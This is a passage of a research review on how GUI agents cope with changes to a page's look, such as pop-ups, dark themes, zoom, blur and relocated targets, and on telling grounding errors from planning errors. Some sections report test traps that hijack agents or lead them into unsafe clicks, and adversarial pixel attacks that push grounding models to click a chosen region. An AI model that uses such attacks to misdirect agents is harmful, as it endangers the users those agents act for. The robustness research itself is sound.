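Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. To measure this, Wu and colleagues calculate an action difference rate, based on edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one sequence into another:

action difference rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

N is the number of steps in the clean run. S counts the steps that the disturbed run replaced, D the steps it left out, and I the steps it added. Each step consists of the relevant screen state beforehand, the action, and the state afterwards. GPT-5.5 lines up the two runs and counts the differences.

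Suppose an agent needs four steps to find a price on a clean page. On the disturbed page, it takes two extra clicks to close a pop-up and then opens a different link to the same product. With one changed step, no missing steps and two extra steps, the rate is (1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.75, although the agent succeeded both times. If the disturbed run had stopped before its first action, all four steps would be missing and the rate would be 1.

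Visual disturbances had the highest average rate, 1.15, compared with 1.06 for temporal, 0.96 for logical and 0.80 for behavioural ones, yet they reduced success the least. Pop-ups help to explain this. An agent may need several attempts to hit a tiny close button, and each attempt raises the rate, but once the pop-up is gone the task is as easy as before. Rates varied widely within the visual category. Among pairs of runs that both succeeded, the pop-up with the tiny button had one of the highest rates, 1.60, and the text shadow had one of the lowest, 0.24. The text shadow's rate is the only figure for text styling, and it suggests that agents carried on much as usual.

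A low rate can also be a bad sign, because an agent that stops early can't add many detours. Mobile-Agent-E had a rate of 0.34 under temporal disturbances, even though calls and notifications made it fail every task.

Visual disturbances' first place in the ranking depends on how much weight each agent gets, and on Mobile-Agent-E, whose visual rate was 1.69. Averaging the five web agents' published rates with equal weight puts visual disturbances last at 1.04, compared with 1.05 for logical, 1.06 for temporal and 1.11 for behavioural disturbances.

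The tests also didn't compare two clean runs with each other. Pairs of successful runs had an average rate of 0.81, but agents often take different routes on identical screens, so part of that figure would probably appear without any disturbance.

### Did appearance changes make agents less safe?

A run counts as safe if the agent takes none of the actions listed as unsafe for the task and causes none of the listed harms. Some traps lead to a page with the message "You are hijacked!", which stands in for real damage.

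Disturbances made every agent less safe. Among the web agents, the largest drop was for Claude Computer Use, whose share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, and the smallest relative drop was 3.2%. Both phone agents were safe in every run without disturbances. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E was safe in 80.0% of runs and AppAgent in 54.3%.

Wu and colleagues don't divide the safety scores by category, so how much appearance changes lowered them is unknown, though the effect was probably small. A deceptive banner gives the agent something unsafe to click, while a new typeface or tighter spacing doesn't. Illegible text could still make an agent press the wrong button, but the near-perfect scores on clean pages suggest that these tasks offered few ways to do harm without misleading content. Claude Computer Use also departed furthest from its clean-page actions under logical disturbances,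 with an action difference rate of 1.79, against 0.67 under visual ones, which is consistent with misleading content causing most of the fall in safety.

### Shifted and rotated elements in StressWeb

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the page's look separately from pop-ups. They generated ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email program, and ran eight models on 149 tasks under six disturbances. Agents are scored on the share of checkpoints they pass, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so they get credit for completing part of a task.

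| Condition | What changes | Average checkpoints passed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | |
| Noise | The page's code gains hidden decoys and broken-up text | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| Failure | Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.2% | 7.7 |
| Chaos | Text changes size; elements rotate and shift | 45.8% | 8.1 |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 10.9 |
| Remap, explained | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 22.6 |
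| Remap, unexplained | The same, without the notice | 26.2% | 27.7 |

All eight models did worse under Chaos. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 11.8, while the other six lost between 4.5 and 8.4. Chaos lowered Opus's score slightly more than pop-ups did. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition and took no more steps under Chaos than on the clean sites.

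Chaos is StressWeb's closest equivalent to a layout test, but it changes text size, rotation and position together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of layout. Few real websites have tilted buttons, and a redesign that moved a menu from the left to the top might do less harm than Chaos, or more if it also hid some of the links.

It's surprising that Chaos did so much damage, since these agents hardly depended on the screenshots for clicking. They also received the page's code and were instructed to identify a button by its text or another property, using coordinates only as a fallback. A button keeps its label when it moves, so the damage probably didn't come from agents relying on remembered positions.

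A shifted element might instead have covered its neighbour and blocked clicks on it. The rate of repeated actions offers some support for this. The same action occurred twice in a row in 58% of runs on the clean sites, compared with 73% under Chaos and 83% when actions failed at random. Agents often repeat a click that has had no effect, so blocked clicks would increase repeats, but confusion about the altered picture could too. Checking the log for clicks that reached the wrong element would show whether clicks were blocked.

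The results also depend on the severity of the disturbances, which Bai and colleagues set to what they consider a moderate level. With a failure rate of 10% instead of 35%, random failures might have done much less damage than Chaos. Double-click buttons would probably still be the hardest condition, because an agent that never discovers the new rule can't get past them.

### Tests of newer models

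More recent work has mostly focused on interruptions. *ENVS* (2026) adds 153 kinds of background activity to OSWorld tasks, such as notifications and another person typing in a different program. Only a few, including one that resizes the window, change the layout of the application the agent needs.

*LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and five open models on six websites in five languages. In its interruption test, the agents received pages as text, with numbered links and forms and no screenshots. A cookie notice appeared first, followed by an advertisement for an app. The "Install the app" link always came before "No thanks", and choosing "Install the app" ended the task in failure.

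Gemini's success rate fell from near 80% to below 20%. GPT-6 Luna lost less and became the best of the eight. These agents received no images, so a banner can ruin a task without changing what the agent sees. The large loss is also partly due to the rules, which ended a run after one wrong choice, and to the models' settings, which kept reasoning to a minimum. Monjur and colleagues allowed two extra steps to deal with the interruptions, but *RealGUINoise* does not.

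*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) has a better design for testing appearance. It contains 152 tasks on six mock websites, and 87 of them are variants of the other tasks, with the same request and conditions for success. Twelve variants only switch to a dark theme, and others redraw the search box with a different outline or shape. Some replace a pop-up calendar with a field for typing the date, which also changes the actions an agent must take. The benchmark scores success from the website's own event log, so the scoring doesn't depend on how the page looks.

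Emelyanov and colleagues ran 24 combinations of model and agent program, including some with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They break the scores down by website and type of interaction, but they don't separate the original tasks from their variants. Matching each dark-theme task with its light-theme original would give 288 pairs from the existing runs, including 96 from the eight combinations that work from screenshots alone.

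One of the eight is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model whose performance collapsed in OpenApps' dark theme. It completed 34% of all the tasks, so it would probably solve about four of the twelve in the light theme. Even if it solved none in the dark theme, that difference alone would be weak evidence of another collapse, and it would take several runs of each task to tell.

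## Whether image-corruption research predicts how screenshot agents fail

Most tests of GUI agents under appearance changes date from 2024 or later, but computer-vision researchers have tested models on corrupted images for much longer. A corruption changes an image's pixels, for example by adding noise or blur, but leaves the depicted objects where they were. Corruptions are easy to produce and standardise, so a corruption score would be a convenient substitute for GUI tests if it predicted how a model handles a new theme or a rearranged page. The score probably gives some guidance on changes that only degrade the picture, but it gives little on changes that move the target. Nobody seems to have tested whether it ranks models correctly.

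### ImageNet-C and its error measure

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made damaged copies of its validation photos and called the result ImageNet-C. It has 15 corruptions:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
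- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photo. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides more than a change in brightness does), so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. For one corruption, the corruption error is

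CE = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a model misclassifies 50% of foggy photos, averaged over the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 80%. The model's corruption error for fog is 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%. But a model that makes few errors on clean photos starts with an advantage, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error rate first. If the clean error rates are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (50 − 24) ÷ (80 − 44), or about 72%.

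The two measures can lead to different conclusions. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of clean photos, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Its mCE was 76.7%, so its lead over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted photos. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed between the two generations, although accuracy had risen greatly.

### Natural changes in photographs

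Artificial noise may not capture the ways real photographs differ from one another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used corrupted or otherwise modified photos, while others used unmodified photos collected differently, such as ImageNetV2, a new attempt to reproduce the original test set.

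Better models score higher on nearly everything, so a raw comparison would mostly show which models are good. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the new-test accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard score. If ordinary models with the same standard score get 74% on the new photos and this one gets 76%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

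Robustness to corruptions only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For robustness to adversarial attacks, which search for the pixel changes that most damage a particular model, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to a few single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to some natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to the natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several kinds of natural shift, and it didn't always work.

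These were image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, so the figure of 0.24 doesn't carry over to current vision-language models. The result still matters here because the prediction was weak even though both kinds of test used photographs and the same categories.

### Answers that stay fixed and answers that must move

A photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog after someone adds snow to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich even made a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, in which some photos slide sideways one pixel at a time, and they count every change in the predicted category as a fault. In symbols, if T is the alteration and f is the model, the test rewards

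f(T(image)) = f(image)

Noise on a screenshot works the same way. If a button's centre is at (1000, 500), it is still there after the noise, and so is the right click. At 70% browser zoom, without reflow and with the page shrinking towards its top left corner, the button moves to (700, 350). The model now has to satisfy

f(T(image)) = g(f(image)), where g(x, y) = (0.7x, 0.7y)

Mathematicians call the first property invariance and the second equivariance. A model that answered (1000, 500) on both screens would miss by about 335 pixels on the second, even though the same stability would earn it a good score on a corruption test.

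When a page reflows, no simple formula gives the new position. The model has to find the button again, and so does the evaluator.

| Appearance change | Where the right click goes | Closest image corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Washed-out colours or a greyscale filter | Same place | Lower contrast or saturation |
| Low-resolution capture | Same place, once the coordinates are scaled back | Pixelation |
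| Dark theme | Usually the same place | Inverted colours, loosely |
| Browser zoom without reflow | A new place that a formula gives | Lower resolution for the lost detail, none for the movement |
| Reflow or relocated elements | A new place that has to be looked up | None |
| Links collapsed into a menu icon | First on the icon, then on the link | None |

A dark theme is hard to classify as an image corruption because it doesn't change the correct answer but can change more than the colours. Zoom only partly resembles a corruption, so a low-resolution test might predict part of the loss that Wang and colleagues measured at 70% zoom. *AgentHijack* uses "common corruptions" for pop-ups and locked screens as well as for shrunken screenshots, which makes the term confusing.

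### Vision-language models on corrupted images

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models cope fairly well with many common corruptions, presumably because their large training sets already contain blurry and badly compressed pictures. Noise, motion blur, defocus blur and snow affected them more. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites MMRobustBench, a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. A model's score on clean images therefore can't replace testing it on corrupted ones.

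The broadest recent test, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), evaluated 11 open models on multiple-choice questions about images altered in 49 ways, most of them at three severities. One set of questions, MMBench, depends heavily on the picture. Removing the image lowered scores on it by an average of 46.7 points across the nine models in the main comparison, compared with 11.9 points on the other set, MMMU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge and reasoning.

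| Alteration | Average drop on MMBench, in points | Average drop on MMMU-Pro, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Left-right mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur, mildest setting | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, less than blur that would barely bother a person. Resampling, which recalculates the pixels as if the image had been resized, and elastic distortion did the most harm, lowering individual models' scores by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes scramble the contents of individual patches, whereas changing the brightness leaves each patch's structure intact, but they did not test this directly.

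Some of the larger drops may come from the benchmark's fixed answer key rather than from model errors. A mirror image changes the right answer to "What is to the left of the tree?", and inverted colours change the right answer to "What colour is the car?", so a model that describes the altered picture correctly would be marked wrong. The 10.1-point drop for inverted colours is therefore a doubtful guide to the effect of dark themes, where a person would still recognise everything and the task's answer stays the same.

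None of these questions requires the model to give coordinates. A model can recognize a spreadsheet in a blurred image and still be unable to click the right cell, because that takes finer detail. Measuring how image corruption affects clicking requires tests on grounding models.

### Noise, low resolution and attacks on grounding models

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested SeeClick, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, three models of roughly 7 to 10 billion parameters, on ScreenSpot-v2. They applied Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, random colour changes and contrast adjustments to the screenshots. They left out rotation, perspective and lighting changes because screenshots aren't taken with a camera.

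None of the four corruptions reduced performance much. The largest drop was 5.27% (probably percentage points), for OS-Atlas under blur. But the test used older models and only one kind of screen set, and its colour changes only imitate those of a real theme.

Low resolution was far worse. Zhao and colleagues limited the image to "256x784 pixels", which probably means 256 patches of 28×28 (784) pixels each. Under the resizing rule for Qwen2.5-VL described earlier, that limit would shrink a full-HD screenshot to 588×336. A menu item 24 pixels high would then be about 7.5 pixels high, roughly a quarter of a patch's height.

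| Target | OS-Atlas, high resolution | OS-Atlas, low resolution | UGround, high resolution | UGround, low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94% | 72% | 96% | 94% |
| Phone, icons | 73% | 41% | 84% | 70% |
| Desktop, text | 93% | 48% | 95% | 85% |
| Desktop, icons | 66% | 26% | 76% | 55% |
| Web, text | 89% | 43% | 92% | 66% |
| Web, icons | 78% | 37% | 78% | 51% |
| **Average** | **82%** | **45%** | **87%** | **70%** |

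UGround's score fell by 2 points on phone text and 26 on web text. Phone apps have larger letters and fewer elements relative to screen size, so they can lose more detail and still be readable. SeeClick, which can't process larger images, averaged 52%.

This result is also relevant to the half-size screenshots in AgentHijack, where unconverted click coordinates might have caused much of the loss. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested give positions relative to the size of the image, which shrinking doesn't affect, so most of the loss in their test should come from missing detail. Their test was much harsher, though, because AgentHijack's 960×540 screenshots have about 2.6 times as many pixels as a 588×336 image.

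Zhao and colleagues then attacked the models. Their program used the model's own image component to find, in 100 small steps, the pixel changes that would most distort its internal description of the screenshot. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. At high resolution, OS-Atlas's hit rate fell from 82% to about 35% and UGround's from 87% to about 52%. The attack removed an even larger share of hits at low resolution.

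A second attack tried to make the model click in an area at the top left of the image, about 38 by 22 pixels on a full-HD screen. Against SeeClick, it succeeded in 76% of cases at low resolution. Against UGround, it succeeded in 23% of cases at low resolution and 10% at high resolution. Against OS-Atlas, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases at either resolution.

Visible blur lowered OS-Atlas's score by about 5 points, while pixel changes designed to be hard to see lowered it by 47. How much a change alters the picture for a person is therefore a bad guide to how much it harms the model. The attacks matter for security, but they are weak evidence about themes and layouts, because web designers don't choose their changes to cause as many errors as possible in OS-Atlas. UGround withstood the first attack better than OS-Atlas at high resolution and the second one worse, which illustrates why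 robustness is hard to treat as one quantity.

### Blurred pages and washed-out colours

Two experiments blurred content inside working or browsable web pages. In one of them, *RealGUINoise*, Wu and colleagues applied one filter that blurs a page and removes its colour, as if behind frosted glass, and another that gives it washed-out night colours. Both filters had a near-zero effect on task success.

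The results for noise and greyscale suggest the same, but the test could easily have missed a drop in performance. Only two of the web agents, Claude Computer Use and Self-Operating Computer, had to read the blurred screen, and together they contributed about nine pairs of results per filter. Pass@3 could also have hidden a drop in reliability.

In their experiment on how a listing's look affects which item an agent picks, Yu and colleagues blurred either the target's picture, by 1 to 8 pixels, or its whole card, including the text, by 1 to 4 pixels. They report that blurring the picture rarely lowered the click rate, while blurring the card lowered it substantially in nearly all settings. They attribute the difference to agents choosing mainly by reading, so that an illegible title matters more than a blurry photo.

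The explanation is plausible, but it fits badly with their own lists of the five versions each agent clicked least. A blurred picture appears on the lists for three of the four agents, and a blurred card appears on none.

| Agent | Version with a blurred picture | Click rate, original | Click rate, blurred | Mention rate, original | Mention rate, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 pixel | 0.320 | 0.060 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
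| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 pixels | 0.320 | 0.070 | 0.550 | 0.598 |
| OpenAI's agent | 1 pixel | 0.364 | 0.233 | 0.648 | 0.588 |
| UI-TARS | 4 pixels | 0.256 | 0.188 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

Blurred cards may still have lowered clicks, but by less than these versions did. Either the contrast is weaker than Yu and colleagues suggest, or someone mixed up the labels.

Qwen3-VL's result is too large to be chance. The model mentioned the item in its reasoning as often as before but almost never clicked it, so it could evidently still identify the item despite the blur. Perhaps it treated a slightly fuzzy product photo as a sign of a poor listing. A corruption test can't reveal an effect like that, because its questions have one right answer and don't measure preference.

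### Moving a target without changing its pixels

*ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite of a corruption, a change that moves pixels without altering them. In each trial, a model had to click a small icon inserted into a screenshot of 3360×1924 pixels. The icon was tested at 1,600 grid positions, with ten backgrounds and three icon styles, for a total of 48,000 trials per model.

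Accuracy depended on where the icon was. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell below 80% in 63% of the grid's cells, GTA1-7B in 46% and Qwen3-VL-8B in 8%. The weak areas were towards the right of the screen for UI-TARS and GTA1, and in a band near the middle for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

Li, Sun and colleagues then took the fifth of the grid where each model did worst, which they call its blind zone. They moved real targets from ScreenSpot-Pro into or out of this zone by shifting the whole screenshot, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The pixels and the instruction stayed the same.

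| Movement of the target | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| From outside the blind zone to inside | −17.6 |
| From inside the blind zone to outside | +8.1 |
| From one place outside to another outside | −0.6 |
| From one place inside to another inside | −0.4 |

The last two rows are the controls. Shifting a screenshot this way can cut a window in half, but that was also true of the controls, and their accuracy hardly changed. If the control shifts were about as large as the others, the targets' new position must have caused the drop in accuracy. GTA1 lost 30.2 points when targets moved into its blind zone, and UI-TARS lost 28.8. Each model lost well over half of its original hits.

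Gaps in training data are one possible cause. When Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out one rectangular region of the screen, the model scored 77% on a test covering the whole screen. It scored 94% to 95% when the examples left out either a range of horizontal positions or a range of vertical ones. Adding examples in the missing region raised the score from 77% to 94%. Real training sets could easily have such gaps, since toolbars and menus tend to sit in the same few places.

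*ScreenHaystack* provides stronger evidence than *GUI-Perturbed* that position matters, and it covers two of the same models. But this doesn't show that position explains the loss from zooming out. When a page shrinks towards its top left corner, its elements move away from the right-hand side, where GTA1 and UI-TARS are weak, which should have helped them. However, the weak areas could be elsewhere on smaller screenshots.

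Noise and blur never move a target, so a model could pass every image-corruption test and still fail to find targets in a third of the screen.

### What would count as prediction

To show that corruption scores predict failures under appearance changes, someone would have to test many models on both and check whether the two scores rank them alike. The usual mCE would be a poor choice for the first score. Saxena and colleagues calculated it for nine models, with Gemma-3-12B in AlexNet's place, and on MMBench it mostly restates how good each model is on clean images:

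| Model | Errors on clean images, relative to Gemma's | mCE on MMBench | mCE on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 71% | 95% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74% | 81% | 89% |
| Molmo2-8B | 79% | 78% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 92% | 85% |

InternVL3.5-14B ranks seventh of the nine models by mean corruption error (mCE) on MMBench and first on MMMU-Pro, where the reference model is Molmo2-8B. Across all nine, the rank correlation between mCE on the two benchmarks is only about 0.18, although the models and corruptions are the same. If corruption scores correlate so weakly when the questions change, they are unlikely to predict much about clicks on a rearranged page.

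A fair test would show every model the same screens in original, corrupted and rearranged form, then compare the drops in accuracy, adjusted for clean accuracy as Taori and colleagues did. It would need many models, because a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level with ten models, and about 0.36 with 30.

It would also need more screens than most of these benchmarks have. With 390 pages and a flip rate of 15%, the standard error of one model's drop is about 2 points. If the models' true drops also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half of the observed variance is noise. Two such scores would correlate at only about 0.5 even if the true drops ranked the models identically. With 3,900 pages, the correlation would be about 0.9.

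No such comparison appears to exist, and the published results can't be combined into one. *VLM-RobustBench* and *ScreenHaystack* share only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. *VenusBench-Mobile* shares that model and a larger one with *VLM-RobustBench*, but the two models had the same score in the ordinary and the dark theme, so they can't be ranked.

The indirect evidence supports a narrower use of corruption tests, as a guide to which kinds of change are risky. Noise and colour changes had little effect on the grounding models that Zhao and colleagues tested, and most agents in the theme experiments also showed no clear loss. Low resolution hurt OS-Atlas and UGround, and screenshot agents generally struggle with small targets. A developer who plans to shrink screenshots therefore has good reason to run a low-resolution test first.

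Image-corruption results can miss a serious failure even when a change to the screen leaves the correct answer the same. For example, they give no reason to expect UI-TARS-1.5-7B's collapse in a dark theme at a single screen resolution. A corruption test that combined inverted colours with shrinking might have caught it, but standard suites apply one alteration at a time.

Wang and colleagues have released both their pages and the program that alters them, so anyone could add noisy, blurred and low-resolution versions of the same 390 screens and run the same three models on them. This test would be too small to rank models, but it would show for the first time whether blur and 70% zoom make a given model miss the same targets.

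## Whether grounding or planning breaks

When Wang and colleagues zoomed web pages out to 70%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's hit rate fell from 91.0% to 84.9% on instructions that name the element to click. Such instructions require no planning, so the loss was in grounding. Most other tests of appearance changes score whole tasks, and a failed task seldom shows whether the agent chose the wrong action or missed the right target. Small specialised models clearly lose some grounding accuracy when a page shrinks. For large general models, the most informative tests suggest that the failure is in planning, at least when a change takes the needed controls out of view. Nobody has separated grounding errors from planning errors for a dark theme.

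### How a missed click comes to look like bad planning

Suppose the calendar agent tries to click Save but clicks five pixels below the button. Nothing happens, so the next screenshot looks the same as the last one, and the model is likely to produce the same coordinates again. After several repeats it reaches the step limit. The log shows an agent that repeated a useless action and never tried another approach.

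*AndroidReality* inspected failed phone runs by hand and named this pattern "Stale-Coordinate Stuck". When an action changed nothing, the agents did not locate the target again. Both grounding and planning are at fault in such a run, because grounding caused the first miss and planning failed to respond to it.

An agent may also assume that the click worked and move on. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in Salesforce's business software, warns that an inaccurate click can mislead an agent about its progress when its memory consists of its past actions and the latest screenshot. The list of past actions includes "clicked Save" whether or not the click hit the button.

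Repeated actions are common in failed runs generally. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) analysed 3,718 runs by 11 models and found that failure was closely associated with repeated actions that made no progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but the lowest score for recovering from its mistakes. (A strong agent may make most of its mistakes in places that are hard to recover from.)

If a task takes ten clicks and the agent never recovers from a miss, the two hit rates for UI-TARS-1.5-7B give

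- ordinary pages: 0.910¹⁰ = 39% of tasks completed
- 70% zoom: 0.849¹⁰ = 19% of tasks completed

The success rate halves even though planning is perfect in both cases. An agent that never missed a click but chose the right action in 91.0% of steps in the first case and 84.9% in the second would have the same two success rates, so we can't tell from the rates alone whether grounding or planning caused the drop.

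The agent would complete far more tasks if it could recover from misses. With one retry after each miss, independent of the first attempt, it would complete 92% of tasks on ordinary pages and 79% at 70% zoom. If the retry always repeated the first attempt's coordinates, the rates would stay at 39% and 19%.

### Four ways to separate them

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-click test | The instruction names the target, and the model predicts one position | It doesn't test planning |
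| Stated intent | Someone compares the element named in the model's reasoning with the place it clicked | The written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose |
| Supplied locations | The agent picks an element, and a program provides its coordinates | A list of elements can help with planning too |
| Split screens | Only the planner, or only the grounding model, sees the changed screen | It needs a two-model agent and two matching screens |

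An experimenter has to apply any of these methods to both the original and the changed screen. An agent that makes mostly planning errors in the light theme could still do worse in the dark theme only because its grounding becomes less accurate.

### Naming the right element and clicking elsewhere

Wang and colleagues catalogued eight types of failure in their single-click tests and published an example of each.

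| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Click region error | The model picks the "Done" button but clicks the wrong spot |
| Location hallucination | It correctly describes "Notifications" and the items above and below it, then gives coordinates somewhere else |
| Spatial reasoning error | Asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", it names the right link but clicks one on the other side |
| Goal hallucination | Asked for the button above a date, it decides to save an activity to the user's favourites |
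| Instruction misinterpretation | Asked to click "Egypt", it goes for the arrow beside the word |
| Text matching bias | It clicks the label "First Name" and not the field below it |
| Visual confusion | It mistakes a pale button for a search box |
| Reasoning drift | It writes that an image is at the bottom of a section, then clicks an unrelated image there |

The "Notifications" example separates grounding from planning well, because the model read the menu correctly and chose the right item, and only the coordinates were wrong. Other error types are harder to classify. The "Side effects" example could equally count as a location hallucination, since the model also named the right link there. The "First Name" error might do no harm on a real site, since clicking a label often puts the cursor in its field.

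These selected examples show that each type occurs, but not how often, or which types became more common at 70% zoom. A simple next step would be to count the errors in which a model named the right target but chose the wrong place, on both the original and zoomed pages, because the models wrote out their reasoning in half of the tests.

In the same tests, relational instructions, which describe the target by its neighbour, lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's hit rate by 63.3 points when it answered directly and by 48.7 points when it reasoned first. The screenshot was the same both times, so part of the difficulty was working out which element to click. GTA1-7B did worse with reasoning under every condition, perhaps because its training rewarded outputting only coordinates.

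*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sets a rule for comparing a model's reasoning with its clicks. It counts a grounding error only if the reasoning names the correct target and the click misses it. If the reasoning names a different target, the paper classes the error as either planning or misreading the state of the screen. For example, an agent might misread a closed menu as open and then plan a step that would be sensible if the menu were open.

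That third category matters for appearance changes because a dark theme could make the selected tab hard to tell from the others without making any button harder to click. The agent would then click accurately but choose the wrong actions. A two-way split between grounding and planning would class this as a planning failure, although the agent had misread the screen.

A language model applied the rule to runs by GPT-5.4-mini and could give each failed task more than one label. It found grounding errors in 27.5% of failures on OSWorld's desktop tasks and in 70.0% on WebForge, a set of web tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many small targets on web pages. The sample included only 50 WebForge tasks, but the gap is a reason not to call either grounding or planning a model's single weakness.

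The click and mention rates in the hotel and shopping tests use a similar comparison, though they don't show where the other clicks went.

### Judges who read the same run differently

People or language models can also read each failed run in full and label its cause. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) checked how far such labels can be trusted. They gave 13 agents the same Android tasks in different apps, such as setting an alarm in several clock apps. The average success rate fell from 43.6% in an established benchmark's apps to 31.4% in new ones. Switching apps changes much more than appearance, because it also changes the steps required.

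Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B, judged the same failed runs. For almost every agent, Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed most to grounding and to carrying out the action. Given six possible causes, Gemini chose the same one as a human annotator in 45.1% of cases and Qwen in 36.4%, with Cohen's kappas of only 0.28 and 0.13, respectively.

Agreement improved to 75.3% and 68.6% when Tran and colleagues merged the six causes into two categories. But one category combines planning and grounding and the other covers everything else, so they don't separate planning failures from grounding failures. The human labels may not be reliable either, as only one person labelled each run.

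This makes other published breakdowns hard to compare. *Agent S2* (2025) reports that planning errors had become the most frequent failure for its agent, which passes clicks to specialised grounding models. In *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents with requests typical of older adults, people examined 63 failed runs by the agent AutoGLM. They attributed 57 to misunderstood requests, functions the agent could not use, or poor planning, and only 2 to errors in seeing or clicking. Many of the requests were indirect or vague, so many misunderstandings are to be expected. Both studies used unchanged screens, so their results do not show how a new theme or layout would affect the same agents.

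### Supplying the target's location

If a program supplies the coordinates, inaccurate clicks can no longer cause a failure. *D-GARA* (2025) used this setup on Android phones, with the model choosing an action from the screenshot and the program taking the position from the phone's description of the screen. Without the program's coordinates, Gemini 2.5's success rate fell by almost 35%. The drop was smaller for AgentCPM-GUI, which was trained for GUI work.

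The experiment then added interruptions such as pop-ups. Even with the coordinates supplied, AgentCPM-GUI's success rate dropped from 59.9% to 27.0%. The agent must have handled the interruptions badly, since inaccurate clicks can't explain the drop. Running the same comparison with a dark theme or a tablet layout would isolate their effect on planning, but *D-GARA* doesn't include such appearance changes.

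Two older experiments changed the layout but let the model choose from numbered elements, which in effect gave it their locations. GPT-4V in OSWorld's window tests and GPT-4o on phones with rearranged icons both did worse because something they needed was no longer in view. This is evidence of weak planning in large general models, though both models date from 2024 or earlier.

Ullrich and colleagues compared GPT-4o with and without the accessibility tree, which lets the agent refer to elements by number.

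| Test in OpenApps | GPT-4o with screenshot and tree | GPT-4o with screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, default theme | 100% | 11% |
| Simple tasks, dark theme | 100% | 11% |
| Adding to-do items, ten fonts, palettes and languages | 100% in all ten | 0% in all ten |
| Longer tasks across several apps, at least one step right | 67% | 0% |
| Longer tasks across several apps, average score | 0.22 | 0.00 |

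GPT-4o completed all the simple tasks when given the tree of screen elements, so it could evidently plan them. Its failures with screenshots alone came from misreading the screen or giving wrong coordinates. On the longer tasks, it often got one step right but seldom finished, so planning limited it there even when it had the tree.

The comparison is nearly useless for measuring the effect of the dark theme. GPT-4o scored perfectly in both themes when it had the tree, which is the same in both, and its score without the tree was too low to fall much. A better design would give the planner only the screenshot and use the tree only to convert the element it chooses into a position.

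*SCUBA* describes a single case, again a selected one, in which an agent wrote that it should click the "Edit" button at the top of the page but first gave the wrong coordinates. Claude Sonnet 4 avoids this kind of error when it works through Browser-Use, a program that numbers the elements on the page, because it only has to give a number.

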